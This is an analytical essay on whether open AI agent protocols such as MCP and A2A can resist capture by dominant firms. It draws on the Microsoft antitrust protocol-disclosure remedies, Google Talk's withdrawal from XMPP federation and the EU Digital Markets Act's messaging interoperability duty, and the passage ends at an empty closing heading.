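# Whether open agent interoperability protocols can resist capture by dominant AI firms

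## What agent protocols do and what capturing one would mean

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions for a user, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or buying a train ticket. Agent interoperability protocols are published sets of rules that let agents from different makers use the same outside tools and hand work to one another. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025. MCP connects AI applications to tools and data, while A2A lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. Anyone may use either for free. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both. The AAIF's largest funders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

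Those funders also sell the models, applications and cloud services that agents run on. A protocol can therefore be free for everyone while a few firms still decide which agents succeed and who can monitor them. Earlier disputes over server software, chat services, bank data and phones involved much the same problem.

### Why agents need protocols

A language model on its own only produces text. It can suggest steps, but the user has to carry them out, becoming what the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls "its hands". The model also guesses at whatever it cannot see. Tools remove these problems, but somebody has to write the code that connects each application to each service.

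Connecting 20 AI applications to 50 services could take 1,000 separate connectors. If everyone follows one protocol, each application and each service needs to implement it only once, for a total of 70 implementations. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, call the extra work an "integration tax" and credit MCP with reducing it. The problem is steeper when agents work with other agents, since ten agents make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950. A protocol does not reduce the number of pairs, but it spares developers from writing custom code for each one. Before A2A, engineers in supply chain and financial services repeatedly had to write such code, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

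### One request, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper types "find the plumber's October invoice and file it" into an AI application on her laptop. The application, called the "host" in MCP, runs one MCP client for each outside service. Each client requests tools from an MCP server, the program that offers them. In this example, one server belongs to her mail provider and another to a document archive.

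Under the specification dated 28 July 2026, each client can begin by sending a `tools/list` message. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool accepts. The mail provider might offer `search_messages` and the archive `save_document`. The application gives these descriptions to the language model along with the bookkeeper's sentence, and the model picks a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" for this reason. The model outputs a tool name and some search terms, and the client sends them to the server in a second message, `tools/call`, so the model never contacts the server directly.

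MCP makes authorisation optional, but the mail provider will want its server to require it before searching private mail. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server answers a request without credentials with the error code 401 and a pointer to an authorisation server, the program that handles logins. The bookkeeper's browser opens, she approves the connection, and the client receives an access token that it must attach to every later request. The token works only for the mail provider's server and has a scope, such as permission to read but not to change anything.

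The server now searches the mailbox and returns the invoice. The application adds the result to what the model can read, and the model selects `save_document`. Two things can interrupt the filing. If the archive's token allows only reading, its server returns the code 403 with the missing scope, and the client has to request wider permission. If the archive holds two folders for the plumber, its server can return the status `input_required` with a question. The application shows the question to the bookkeeper, and the client resends the original call with her answer. Then the archive stores the invoice, its server returns a confirmation, and the model outputs a confirmation for her.

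The mail provider received a search, and the archive received a document and a choice of folder. Only the application had the whole conversation. This separation is deliberate. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should not be able to read the full conversation or see into each other, and the host enforces consent. The host's maker also has some latitude over what the bookkeeper gets to approve. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it uses "SHOULD", which in standards documents marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. It also prescribes no particular interface, so an application may ask her before every change to the archive or not ask at all.

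The July version also removed sessions. Each request now carries everything a server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can handle any request, and a firm can run MCP servers on ordinary web infrastructure. The tool's name is in a header outside the message body, so a gateway between client and server can route or block a call without reading the body, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

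An agent uses A2A when it needs another agent's help with a job. Say the invoice has an odd tax rate, and the bookkeeper's agent passes the question to an agent that an accounting firm runs. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact. The agent card is a file at a fixed address on the accounting firm's website that lists what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The bookkeeper's agent reads the card and sends a message. The firm's agent may reply at once or open a task, which has an identifier and a state, such as submitted, working, waiting for input, completed or failed. The bookkeeper's agent can check the state from time to time or receive updates. When the work is done, it collects an artifact, which here might be a corrected ledger entry.

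The bookkeeper's agent cannot see how the accounting firm's agent reached the answer, because A2A treats the other agent's model, memory, plan and tools as opaque. The accounting agent may call MCP servers without the bookkeeper's side knowing. Her agent can ask to cancel the task, but the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that success "is not guaranteed", since the task may have finished or reached a stage at which the other side does not support stopping.

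### What "open" covers

People who call these protocols open mean one or more of three things. First, the text is public, so any developer can build a client or server from it. Second, the licence is free. A2A, for instance, uses the Apache licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the work, and so start a fork, an independent version that begins as a copy. Third, outsiders can take part in changing the text, though this doesn't determine who has the final vote. MCP's changes go through numbered public proposals, such as number 2567, which removed sessions. Under a policy in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a feature marked for removal must stay for at least twelve months, which gives small developers time to adapt.

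Agent protocols don't in themselves give anyone access to data. An MCP server exposes only what its owner chooses, and Moure and colleagues stress that services "must still opt in". They add that platforms commonly share a user's posts and files but seldom the behavioural profiles built from them, so a newcomer with full protocol support still starts out knowing less about the user than those platforms do.

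Openness does not bring customers or computing capacity either. A start-up that writes a flawless MCP client may still have no users. It may also need servers to run agents on, a place in the directories where people look for tools, and a model good enough to choose the right tool. MCP's free licence does not stop a developer from withdrawing access to its models. Anthropic, for example, temporarily cut off the coding application Windsurf from direct access to its Claude models when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, as Moure and colleagues recount.

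### Capture and its three routes

A protocol is captured when it stays formally open but one firm, or a few, can steer it or its use against rivals and users. Having the most popular product is not capture. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* quotes Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation, who says dominance in open source "emerges from merit and not vendor control", and sometimes it plainly does. The difference shows when the leading firm starts to treat others badly. If they can leave without too much difficulty, the firm has a lead but has not captured the protocol.

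Suppose a hypothetical company, Northgate, wants to tilt the market for office agents in its favor. Its most direct route is *control of the specification*, the power to decide what goes into the protocol's text. Northgate employs most of the engineers who approve changes, and they add a rule requiring every agent to prove its identity with a credential that only Northgate's login service issues. The text remains public and free, but every rival now needs Northgate's cooperation to log in. Rivals could fork the protocol and delete the rule, but that would help only if the services their agents connect to also adopted the fork.

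Northgate could also leave the protocol's text unchanged and rely on *control of the products*, meaning the applications, hosting, directories or services without which the protocol is of little use. It owns the assistant that most offices have installed. The assistant's directory lists Northgate's invoicing tool first and a competitor's on the fourth page, though both follow the protocol equally well. Forking the protocol would not help, because a new text would not change the directory's rankings. In *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) foresee a commercial variant in which agents pay for better placement in discovery services, much as advertisers pay search engines.

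*Refusal of access* means denying or withdrawing a connection that the protocol makes technically possible. Suppose Northgate buys the document archive from the earlier example. The bookkeeper switches to a start-up's assistant and approves the connection, but the archive's authorisation server will not issue a token to that assistant. Both programs are following the protocol. Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients must obtain an identifier before the login flow starts, so the archive can tell whose client is connecting. The MCP specification does not cover how authorisation servers work internally. A firm that refuses access need not be an AI developer. Moure and colleagues report that Salesforce, Atlassian and Notion limited the access of Glean, a company that searches across workplace software, while launching products that compete with it.

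### Why a firm gives a protocol away

Two economic ideas, network effects and switching costs, explain much of what firms do with protocols. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable as more people use it or connect to it. Switching costs are what a customer loses by moving to a rival, such as time, saved work, habits and fees.

Suppose two assistants cost the same. Assistant A is worth $10 a month to a typical user before it connects to anything, and assistant B, the better design, is worth $14. Each connected service adds 5 cents to an assistant's monthly value. At first every assistant needs its own connectors, and A has attracted 400 services because it has more users, while B has attracted 100. Then all 400 services adopt a shared protocol.

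| Monthly worth to the user | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| With no services | $10 | $14 |
| Separate connectors (400 and 100 services) | $30 | $19 |
| Shared protocol (400 services each) | $30 | $34 |

With separate connectors, the worse assistant leads by $11, and that lead tends to grow because service makers write connectors first for whichever assistant has more users. The shared protocol instead gives B, the better assistant, a $4 lead.

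Yet A's users may stay, because a new assistant would have to learn their preferences and they would have to set up their routines and permissions again. If they value avoiding that trouble at $120, a gain of $4 a month from switching would take 30 months to make up for it. For a user who looks only a year ahead, the $48 gain falls $72 short, so A's maker could charge that user up to $72 a year more before leaving made sense, unless B's maker paid people to move. Across a million such users, that is up to $72 million a year, compared with $400,000 from charging each of the 400 services a $1,000 licence fee. If users could take their history with them and the cost of switching fell to $24, the $48 gain would exceed it, and A's maker would have no room to raise its price.

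So a firm can give the protocol away and earn money from what surrounds it. This makes most sense for a firm that does not already lead in connections, because outsiders will then build connectors it would otherwise have to write or pay for. A leader in A's position would rather keep its connectors private. Anthropic was a challenger when it published MCP. Moure and colleagues write that OpenAI had taken the early lead with ChatGPT.

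Companies already offer services around MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude assistant. Anthropic offers the servers' developers dashboards that track use and errors, and it gives employers controls to connect a whole workforce at once. Amazon and Cloudflare provide hosting for MCP servers. None of these services closes the protocol, and some make it much more useful, but they can also create switching costs. For example, Moure and colleagues noted in July 2025 that OpenAI gave developers no way to read a user's ChatGPT "memories", even with the user's consent.

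### Plural oversight

Capture can also affect safety and accountability. Plural oversight means that several independent parties can observe, check or stop what an agent does. For the bookkeeper's invoice, these parties might be her employer, the archive and an outside auditor, each with its own record and its own way to stop the agent.

Competition among assistants does not guarantee independent oversight. Even if the bookkeeper can choose among ten good assistants and switch easily, her current supplier is the only one who can oversee her agent if each maker alone holds the full record of what its agent did. The mail provider and the archive hold only fragments, because MCP keeps the rest from them to protect her privacy. Once her agent delegates through A2A, even the assistant's maker may see only task states and a result. Du and colleagues warn that without tamper-proof audit trails it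 is hard to assign responsibility when an agent goes wrong. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) found that several of the most popular MCP integrations were unofficial, which raises doubts about who can audit them.

Competition might even make oversight worse. Requests for confirmation slow people down, so a maker that drops them could win customers from one that keeps them. Oversight could also improve without competition if a regulator ordered a single dominant firm to open its logs to independent inspectors.

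### Two hypotheses

Optimists argue that open protocols keep agent markets contestable. When any application can reach any service, models become easier to swap, small firms can use connectors built by others, and users leave companies that mistreat them. Moure and colleagues hold this view with conditions. They want major platforms to give accredited developers free access to user data, with the user's consent, and they want an assistant's memory to be portable.

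The sceptical hypothesis is that power shifts to whatever the protocol does not cover. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* gives the example of Android, whose code is open, though Google has leverage over phone makers through its apps and services. *From Glue-Code to Protocols* (2025) names coordination services, key data sources and popular extensions as likely places for new lock-in among agents. The two camps overlap, since Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss also helped write *MCP in Practice*, which warns that protocols without safeguards "may simply relocate bottlenecks".

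## Microsoft's server protocols and the orders to disclose them

Between 1998 and 2011, competition authorities in the United States and the European Union tried to make Microsoft share the protocols that connected Windows PCs to office servers. Windows had more than 90% of the market for PC operating systems, so a server that worked poorly with it was hard to sell. Microsoft also sold operating systems for servers, and its rivals in that market depended on technical information that only Microsoft had.

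### How Windows PCs worked with office servers

Office workers around 2000 used a shared server mainly to store files, print and log in. The EU court's 2007 judgment, which Fortune (2007) reprinted in full, describes the arrangement. In a Windows network, employees had accounts on a machine called a domain controller. They typed their passwords once, on their own PCs, and did not have to enter them again for the network's file servers and printers.

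With Windows 2000, Microsoft moved these accounts into a new directory, Active Directory, and adopted a login protocol called Kerberos, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed and published. Under Kerberos, a PC obtains an encrypted ticket from the domain controller and presents it to each server in place of a password. The published standard leaves a field in the ticket for additional data. Microsoft put a list of the user's groups there, in its own format, which outsiders could not freely use. Windows servers relied on that list to decide which files the user could open. A rival's login server could therefore follow the public standard exactly and still issue tickets that Windows file servers could not fully use.

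A company that upgraded could run old and new servers side by side, but it got the full benefit of Active Directory only after switching its network to "native mode". It could then no longer use domain controllers that worked only with the previous generation of Windows, including those made by Microsoft's rivals.

One of those rivals was Samba, a free program that lets a Linux or Unix machine act as a file and print server for Windows PCs. Its developers had no documentation from Microsoft, so they studied the messages that Windows machines exchanged and wrote software that produced the same responses. Each change in Windows could mean more of this work. Microsoft cited Samba's existence as proof that competitors needed no documentation. Samba's creator, Andrew Tridgell, recounts in *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols* (2007) how the Samba developer Jeremy Allison explained at a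 hearing in November 2003 that the lack of documentation was holding the project back.

Sun Microsystems, which sold servers with its own operating system, had asked Microsoft for the information in a letter of September 1998. The judgment quotes the letter and the reply (Court of First Instance, 2007). Microsoft's vice-president Paul Maritz wrote that the information was already available through Microsoft's programme for developers, and that Sun could reach Active Directory through LDAP, a standard directory protocol. Both companies had a point, because interoperability comes in degrees. Sun could look up a user through LDAP, but it could not build a server that participated fully in a Windows network. The European Commission, the EU's competition authority, concluded that the available methods gave rivals too little interoperability to stay viable.

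Microsoft also argued that disclosure would let rivals clone its products. The Commission replied that a specification, which describes the messages programs exchange, is different from the source code that produces them. Two programmers can implement the same specification in quite different ways. The court accepted this distinction.

Microsoft changed Kerberos in practice without needing MIT's approval. MIT's specification stayed public, but Microsoft's version came with nearly every office PC, so rivals had to match it. A company can therefore capture a formally open protocol by controlling the products that use it, even if it doesn't control the specification.

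### Java and incompatible extension

The US case against Microsoft produced much fuller evidence of intent. That evidence concerned Java, a programming technology Sun designed so that one program could run on any computer with a layer of software called a Java runtime. If developers had written most of their programs in Java, buyers would have had less reason to insist on Windows.

Microsoft took a licence from Sun in March 1996 to distribute and adapt Java, then built its own runtime and programming tools. Java programs sometimes have to call operating system functions, and Sun was sponsoring a method of doing this that kept programs easy to move between systems. Microsoft wrote a different method and left Sun's out. Its tools also added keywords that only its runtime could execute properly, switched them on by default and gave no warning. A developer could write what she believed was a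 portable program and end up with one that ran only on Windows. The stated aim in one internal document was "Kill cross-platform Java by grow[ing] the polluted Java market". When a court ordered Microsoft in November 1998 to support Sun's method, the work took a few weeks, which suggests that technical difficulty had not been the obstacle.

In 2001, the appeals court overturned the finding that Microsoft had broken the law by building and promoting its own incompatible Java runtime, because that runtime ran Java programs faster on Windows. The court still held Microsoft liable for deceiving developers, for deals that made dozens of software companies treat its runtime as the default, and for threatening the chipmaker Intel over Intel's work on Java. By this reasoning, a dominant firm may extend a shared standard in ways that only its own products support, if the extension brings a real benefit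 and the firm does not lie about it or force it on others. Anyone judging a vendor's extensions to MCP would find it similarly hard to tell a useful addition from one meant to lock developers in.

### The US judgment of 2002

The same appeals court found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly against Java and the Netscape web browser, but it overturned an order to break up the company. The federal government and some states then settled with Microsoft, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly imposed nearly identical terms in the case of the states that refused to settle. Her judgments took effect in November 2002 and were due to last five years.

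One clause, Section III.E, required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with its servers, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Nobody had proved that withholding these protocols broke US law. The judge approved the clause as "forward-looking" because software on rival servers might grow into a platform that competed with Windows, as Netscape and Java once might have done. Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, trace many of the later problems to this aim, because the court ordered a product for customers it had not identified.

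A technical committee of software experts checked the documentation at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft chose one member, the plaintiffs chose another, and those two picked a third. The committee could read the Windows source code. Its engineers tested the documentation mainly by using it to build a working prototype of each protocol. Whenever they got stuck, they logged a "technical documentation issue" for Microsoft to resolve.

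Microsoft delivered 5,000 pages of documentation in August 2002, and everyone involved expected the complete set by February 2003. By spring 2006, so many issues were unresolved that Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the documentation. Its staff working at least partly on compliance grew from 10 in July 2003 to 630 in January 2008, and the documentation passed 25,000 pages. The judge praised Microsoft's cooperation with the plaintiffs but blamed the company alone for the delay and found that "practically speaking" it had failed to comply.

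Some of the delay was innocent, because Microsoft had never formally documented these protocols, even for its own staff. During the rewrite it found protocols in Windows that it had overlooked, and two outside firms then searched the code for more. MCP and A2A avoid this problem as long as products follow the public specifications, but it would return if a dominant assistant came to rely on undocumented behaviour.

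The parties extended the licensing duty in 2006, and in January 2008 the judge extended almost all the other provisions to match. A third extension, of eighteen months, followed in 2009 to give protocol licensing "a full opportunity to succeed", according to the motion in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2009). The Justice Department eventually declared the documents "substantially complete", according to CodeGuru's *DoJ May OK Microsoft to Collect Protocol Royalties*. But a status report from the U.S. Department of Justice (2011), filed three weeks before the judgment expired, describes engineers still working through documentation issues.

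Few companies used the disclosed protocols. Page and Childers count four licensees in July 2003 and 47 in February 2008, of which 16 were making products. Those products handled specific server tasks. Six companies had licences to build a general-purpose server, the kind most likely to challenge Windows, but none had built one. Price does not explain the low uptake well, since Microsoft suspended royalties in 2006 and put the documents on its website for free in 2008.

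Page and Childers conclude that most developers didn't need the protocols because they could add their own software to Windows PCs or use internet standards. By 2008, web applications and Apple's computers were a bigger threat to Windows than any rival office server. Page and Childers also think the committee should have asked whether real developers got their problems solved instead of testing for perfection. By mid-2008, Microsoft had closed all but twelve of the 1,276 issues that arose from licensees.

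Their argument has force, but licence counts miss the companies that gave up earlier or never signed. The US programme at first charged a royalty on each copy and made no provision for free software, which anyone may copy without keeping count. Samba, probably the most capable user of the documents, could not accept such terms. Tridgell (2007) writes in *The PFIF Agreement* that the programme's confidentiality rules also did some harm to cooperation between competitors. Their engineers used to meet at regular events to test their file-sharing software together, but this declined partly because many of the companies had signed secrecy agreements with Microsoft.

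### The European order of 2004

Sun took its complaint to the European Commission in December 1998. The Commission sent Microsoft three rounds of formal objections, surveyed the market and reached its decision on 24 March 2004. Unlike the US courts, it ruled on the withholding itself, finding that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by refusing to supply the information since October 1998. *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007), the official summary, adds that Sun and others had received similar information about earlier versions of Windows through a licence to the telecoms company AT&T. Microsoft had therefore stopped supplying information that rivals already relied on. By then it held at least 60% of the market for office server systems.

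The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, a sum that also covered an unrelated abuse involving its media player. It gave the company 120 days to offer complete and accurate specifications to any firm that wanted to build a competing office server. These had to include the protocols that servers used among themselves, so that a rival's machine could work alongside Microsoft's domain controllers. The Commission also barred Microsoft from charging for the "strategic value" that came from its market power. Without that rule, Microsoft could have obeyed the order and still kept rivals out by charging them as much as access to Windows users was worth to them.

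Microsoft appealed, and argued with the Commission for years beyond the 120-day deadline over whether the documents were complete and what they should cost. A trustee, the computer scientist Neil Barrett, examined the documents for the Commission. Tridgell recalls that Microsoft announced several times that it was complying, and that the Commission disagreed each time based on Barrett's reviews. The Commission fined Microsoft another €280.5 million in July 2006 for incomplete documentation, and €899 million in February 2008 for the prices it had charged until October 2007. The EU's General Court reduced the 2008 fine to €860 million in 2012.

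The Commission lost allies during the appeal as Microsoft reached settlements with Sun, the server company Novell, an industry association and others, worth about $3.6 billion by Tridgell's count. Sun could no longer take an active part in the case it had started, and Novell's settlement also removed Jeremy Allison, who worked there. The Free Software Foundation Europe, a non-profit group, stayed on with technical help from Samba's developers, and Tridgell addressed the judges in April 2006. A company that complains about a larger rival can reasonably accept a settlement and withdraw, but a regulator that relies on such companies for expertise may then have too few witnesses.

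On 17 September 2007 the court upheld the disclosure order but annulled parts of the decision about the trustee, which had "no legal basis in Community law", according to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The US committee did not have this problem because Microsoft had agreed to it in the settlement.

### What Samba's developers obtained

In October 2007 Microsoft offered the European documents for a single payment of €10,000, and a licence to the related patents for a separate royalty of 0.4% of sales. The FFII, a group that campaigned against software patents, objected in *EU tells open source to start paying MS patent tax* (2007) that Microsoft had turned its defeat into a victory, because free software projects could not pay such a royalty. Samba's team was also dismayed. Barrett then put Tridgell in touch with the head of Microsoft's licensing team, and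 they went through eight drafts in several weeks, making about 50 changes.

The final agreement dates from 20 December 2007. A new non-profit body, the Protocol Freedom Information Foundation, paid the €10,000 once on behalf of all free software projects. Developers could join it, read the documents in confidence and publish the code they wrote from them, including explanatory comments. The secrecy terms stopped applying three months after a developer left. Microsoft also had to list every patent it might enforce against software that used the protocols, and promised not to sue anyone over unlisted patents. It could add new patents only with plenty of warning. Tridgell had wanted public documents and a patent licence for a flat fee, but the Commission thought it could not require either. Samba's developers still had to design around the listed patents.

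| Date | Event | Time since Sun's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | Sun asks Microsoft for the information | – |
| December 1998 | Sun complains to the European Commission | 0 |
| August 2002 | Microsoft delivers its first documents in the US | 3 years 8 months |
| November 2002 | The US judgments take effect | 3 years 11 months |
| March 2004 | The Commission orders disclosure within 120 days | 5 years 3 months |
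| Spring 2006 | Microsoft agrees to rewrite the US documents | over 7 years |
| September 2007 | The EU court upholds the order | 8 years 9 months |
| December 2007 | Samba's developers get access | 9 years |
| February 2008 | Microsoft puts the US documents online for free | 9 years 2 months |
| May 2011 | The US judgments expire | 12 years 5 months |

The Commission took more than five years to establish that Microsoft had broken the law, and getting usable documents to Samba took almost four more. The EU's later Digital Markets Act removes much of the first stage because it sets duties for the largest platforms in advance. It does less about the second stage, in which engineers and lawyers argue over whether the documents are good enough.

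### How the two remedies compare

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Protocols between Windows PCs and Microsoft's servers | Those protocols and the ones between servers, for files, printing and user accounts |
| Price | Royalties at first, suspended from 2006; documents free from 2008 | €10,000 once; patents at 0.4% of sales |
| Checking | A committee that built prototypes from the documents | A trustee who reviewed the documents, with fines for non-compliance |
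| Result by early 2008 | 47 licensees, 16 with products, no general-purpose server | Samba can use the documents and publish its code |

The US test of the documents was more demanding because it involved engineers trying to build something from them, which soon exposes gaps. But Europe focused more usefully on the server market, where the documents mattered most, while the US judgment was meant to protect competition among PC operating systems. When several states told Judge Kollar-Kotelly that Microsoft had strengthened its hold on the server market during the judgment's five years, she set the point aside as irrelevant to the case.

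Europe also had the stronger threat. The US plaintiffs never asked the judge to find Microsoft in breach of the licensing clause. They relied on negotiation and extra time, which produced better documents but gave Microsoft little reason to hurry.

### Too late, or just enough

Critics of both remedies point out that the markets concerned changed little. *EU Court Holds the Antitrust Line Against Microsoft*, a commentary on the 2007 ruling, adds in its full title that the court "May not have Stemmed its Dominance Tide". Bert Foer, the president of the American Antitrust Institute, called the US remedy a slap on the wrist and noted that Windows still had about 90% of the PC market when the judgment expired. Microsoft had won most of the server market before Europe ordered a remedy, and Sun and Novell had settled by the time Samba saw the documents.

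The U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) reaches the opposite conclusion and credits the case with a fair and open marketplace. This is weak evidence for protocol licensing in particular, because the department was judging its own work and the whole settlement, including rules that protected rival browsers. Microsoft's own conduct is somewhat better evidence. When it agreed to the first extension, Microsoft (2006) promised to keep documenting and licensing the protocols voluntarily after the judgment ended, so the duty changed how the company worked as well as what it published.

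Samba is the best evidence that disclosure kept a rival alive. It still releases new versions in 2026, but its survival alone proves little because it had already lasted for years without Microsoft's documents. Disclosure more clearly helped Samba support Active Directory, the part of Windows that Sun had asked about in its 1998 letter. In December 2012 the team released Samba 4.0, its first version that could serve as an Active Directory domain controller, and credited Microsoft's documentation with helping to make it possible. This gave companies a free way to run a Windows network without a Microsoft server.

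## Google Talk, WhatsApp and the attempts to connect chat services

Unlike Samba's developers, who needed documents that Microsoft withheld, developers of chat software in the 2000s had a complete public protocol. Even so, Google, the biggest company in their network, cut them off from its users in 2013. Regulators in the United States and the EU have tried to make dominant chat services connect to rivals, with little success so far.

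### How federation works

Email is federated. A Gmail user can write to someone at a university because the two mail servers exchange messages, and neither person needs an account with the other's provider. Most chat services carry messages only between their own users, so the owner of a large network keeps the benefit of its size.

XMPP, the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol, applied the email model to chat. It began in 1999 as an open-source project called Jabber, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards, adopted it in 2004. For example, when Ana writes to Ben from her jabber.org account, her app sends the message to the jabber.org server. That server uses the part of Ben's address after the @ sign to find the XMPP server his employer runs, and sends the message there. The employer's server then delivers it to whichever app Ben uses.

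A provider can support XMPP between apps and its own server without connecting that server to anyone else's. Facebook did this from 2010, letting people log in to its chat with an independent XMPP app but reach only other Facebook users. WhatsApp built its service on a modified version of XMPP and kept it closed.

### Google Talk joins and leaves

Google launched Google Talk in August 2005 and connected it to other XMPP servers in January 2006. It was a newcomer competing with AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo. Google promised in its documentation that people could choose a provider on features and price "while still being able to talk to anyone you want". Someone who ran a server at home could chat with Google's users without opening a Google account. Google's own users could log in with independent apps, some of which encrypted conversations so that even Google could not read them. No official Google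 app offered that, according to the digital rights group EFF.

In May 2013 Google announced Hangouts, a replacement for Google Talk that did not connect to other servers. Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts* (2013) reported a test in which some XMPP support remained, but contacts on outside servers no longer appeared. EFF complained that Google did not tell users they would stop seeing these contacts online if they switched to Hangouts.

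*Hangouts wont hangout with other* (2013) reports that Nikhyl Singhal, Google's manager for real-time communication, called dropping XMPP a difficult decision. The company cited new technical demands and said that few services had joined the federation and that much of the outside traffic was spam. Days earlier, Microsoft had announced that its Outlook.com mail service would connect to Google Talk through XMPP. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, complained that Microsoft was taking advantage of Google's openness without offering the same in return.

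Spam was a real problem, since anyone can set up an XMPP server and send invitations from it. But Google had already suspended federation once and then reinstated it (Free Software Foundation, 2013), so a permanent break was not the only option. The technical argument is even weaker, because Google could have published the new Hangouts protocol, as EFF urged. Page's complaint is the most convincing of the three. Google had joined as a newcomer that stood to gain contacts, but by 2013 it had Gmail and Android, and an open connection mostly gave other companies access to Google's users.

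Google was able to stop exchanging messages with other XMPP servers without changing the protocol. A free licence let anyone copy the software and run a server, as people still do, but it did not require Google to connect to those servers. Their users could no longer reach contacts who had Google accounts through XMPP. A2A has the same weakness, because an agent's operator can refuse requests from any other agent.

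### The condition on AOL

No regulator had ordered Google to stay connected, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, had once set such a requirement for AOL, which ran the leading chat services of the time, AIM and ICQ. In 1999 AOL repeatedly blocked Microsoft's new messenger from reaching AIM users. The FCC imposed the requirement as a condition of AOL's merger with the cable and media company Time Warner in January 2001.

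The condition applied to advanced services, such as video chat, that AOL might offer over Time Warner's cable lines, but not to ordinary text messages. Before launching such a service, AOL had to either adopt a public standard for connecting servers or sign a contract to connect with one competitor and then add two more within 180 days. AOL could also ask the FCC to lift the condition if it could show that circumstances had changed.

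AOL did neither of the first two things. In 2003 it asked the FCC to lift the condition, arguing that Microsoft and Yahoo had gained users and that the market was not tipping towards AOL, and the FCC agreed that August. During those two and a half years, neither Microsoft nor Yahoo got a connection to AOL's users. The condition may have discouraged AOL from using its lead in text to dominate video, but any such effect is hard to separate from that of its competitors' growth. Microsoft and Yahoo linked their services in 2006 by private agreement.

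The FCC had tied the duty to a product that AOL could simply decline to launch, so AOL could comply without connecting to anyone.

### What Article 7 requires

Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids that weakness by covering the ordinary messages people already send. It applies only to the chat services the European Commission has designated, which are Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Apple's iMessage met these thresholds, but the Commission accepted Apple's argument that it was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers (Bourreau and Krämer, 2026, *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services*). The Commission also did not designate Gmail or Outlook.com, partly because email already runs on open standards.

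Meta has to publish an offer with the technical details and terms, and connect any qualifying provider that asks, free of charge. Other providers have no duty to ask, and individual users can refuse. BirdyChat and Haiket, the two apps that have connected to WhatsApp, do not have to connect to each other. Article 7 therefore creates separate links to Meta's services rather than a federation like XMPP.

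Encryption makes these links harder to build than XMPP's. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Article 7 requires Meta to preserve that level of security, and Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) states that outside apps must match it. The outside app encrypts the message on the sender's phone, using the protocol WhatsApp uses or an equivalent one, and WhatsApp's servers pass it on without being able to read it.

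Meta still cannot control what the other app does with a message after decrypting it. WhatsApp also receives information about people who never signed up for it, such as their usernames, IP addresses and the groups they create. Bourreau and Krämer therefore call it unrealistic to expect no loss of security. Signal and Threema, two apps known for privacy, announced before the DMA took effect that they would not connect.

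### Who has connected

| Function | WhatsApp's duty began | First outside app connected |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files between two people | March 2024 | November 2025 |
| Group chats | September 2025 | December 2026 |
| Voice and video calls | Due September 2027 | – |

The first connection came 20 months after the duty began. That is much less than the nine years between Sun's complaint and Samba's access to Microsoft's documents, but the companies that have connected are tiny. BirdyChat, since renamed Balsio, ties chat to a set of productivity tools, and Haiket specialises in voice messages with live transcription. Balsio was the only one ready when Meta opened WhatsApp groups to outside apps in December 2026, according to *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026).

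Figures on use are scarce. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published in April, found it "too soon" to judge the effect and gave no number of users. The closest available figure is BirdyChat's waiting list of 50,000 people, who were given access when the app launched fully in Europe, according to PPC Land's *BirdyChat opens to 50k waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe*. Even if all of them joined, WhatsApp would have at least 900 EU users for each one, based on the 45 million threshold alone. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) nonetheless lists the new messaging services among the DMA's benefits. These services show that the connection works, but two start-ups are weak evidence of stronger competition.

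The connection is also awkward to use. As Digitec's *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* describes, WhatsApp turns it off by default, so a BirdyChat user first has to persuade each friend to find the setting. BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, complained in March 2025 that Meta's offer lacked basic functions such as editing or deleting messages and finding people on the other service. Bourreau and Krämer note that a dominant company has little reason to make such a connection work well.

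*Interoperability for number-independent interpersonal communications services under the DMA* (Taş, Wiewiorra and Liebe, 2023) reports a survey of 2,826 people in Germany, in which 52% of chat users wanted the connection to other chat services off until they chose it, while 31% wanted it on from the start. Meta's default is harder to blame on Meta alone because it matches what most users said they preferred, though it also keeps the number of connected users low.

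### Whether the duty came too late

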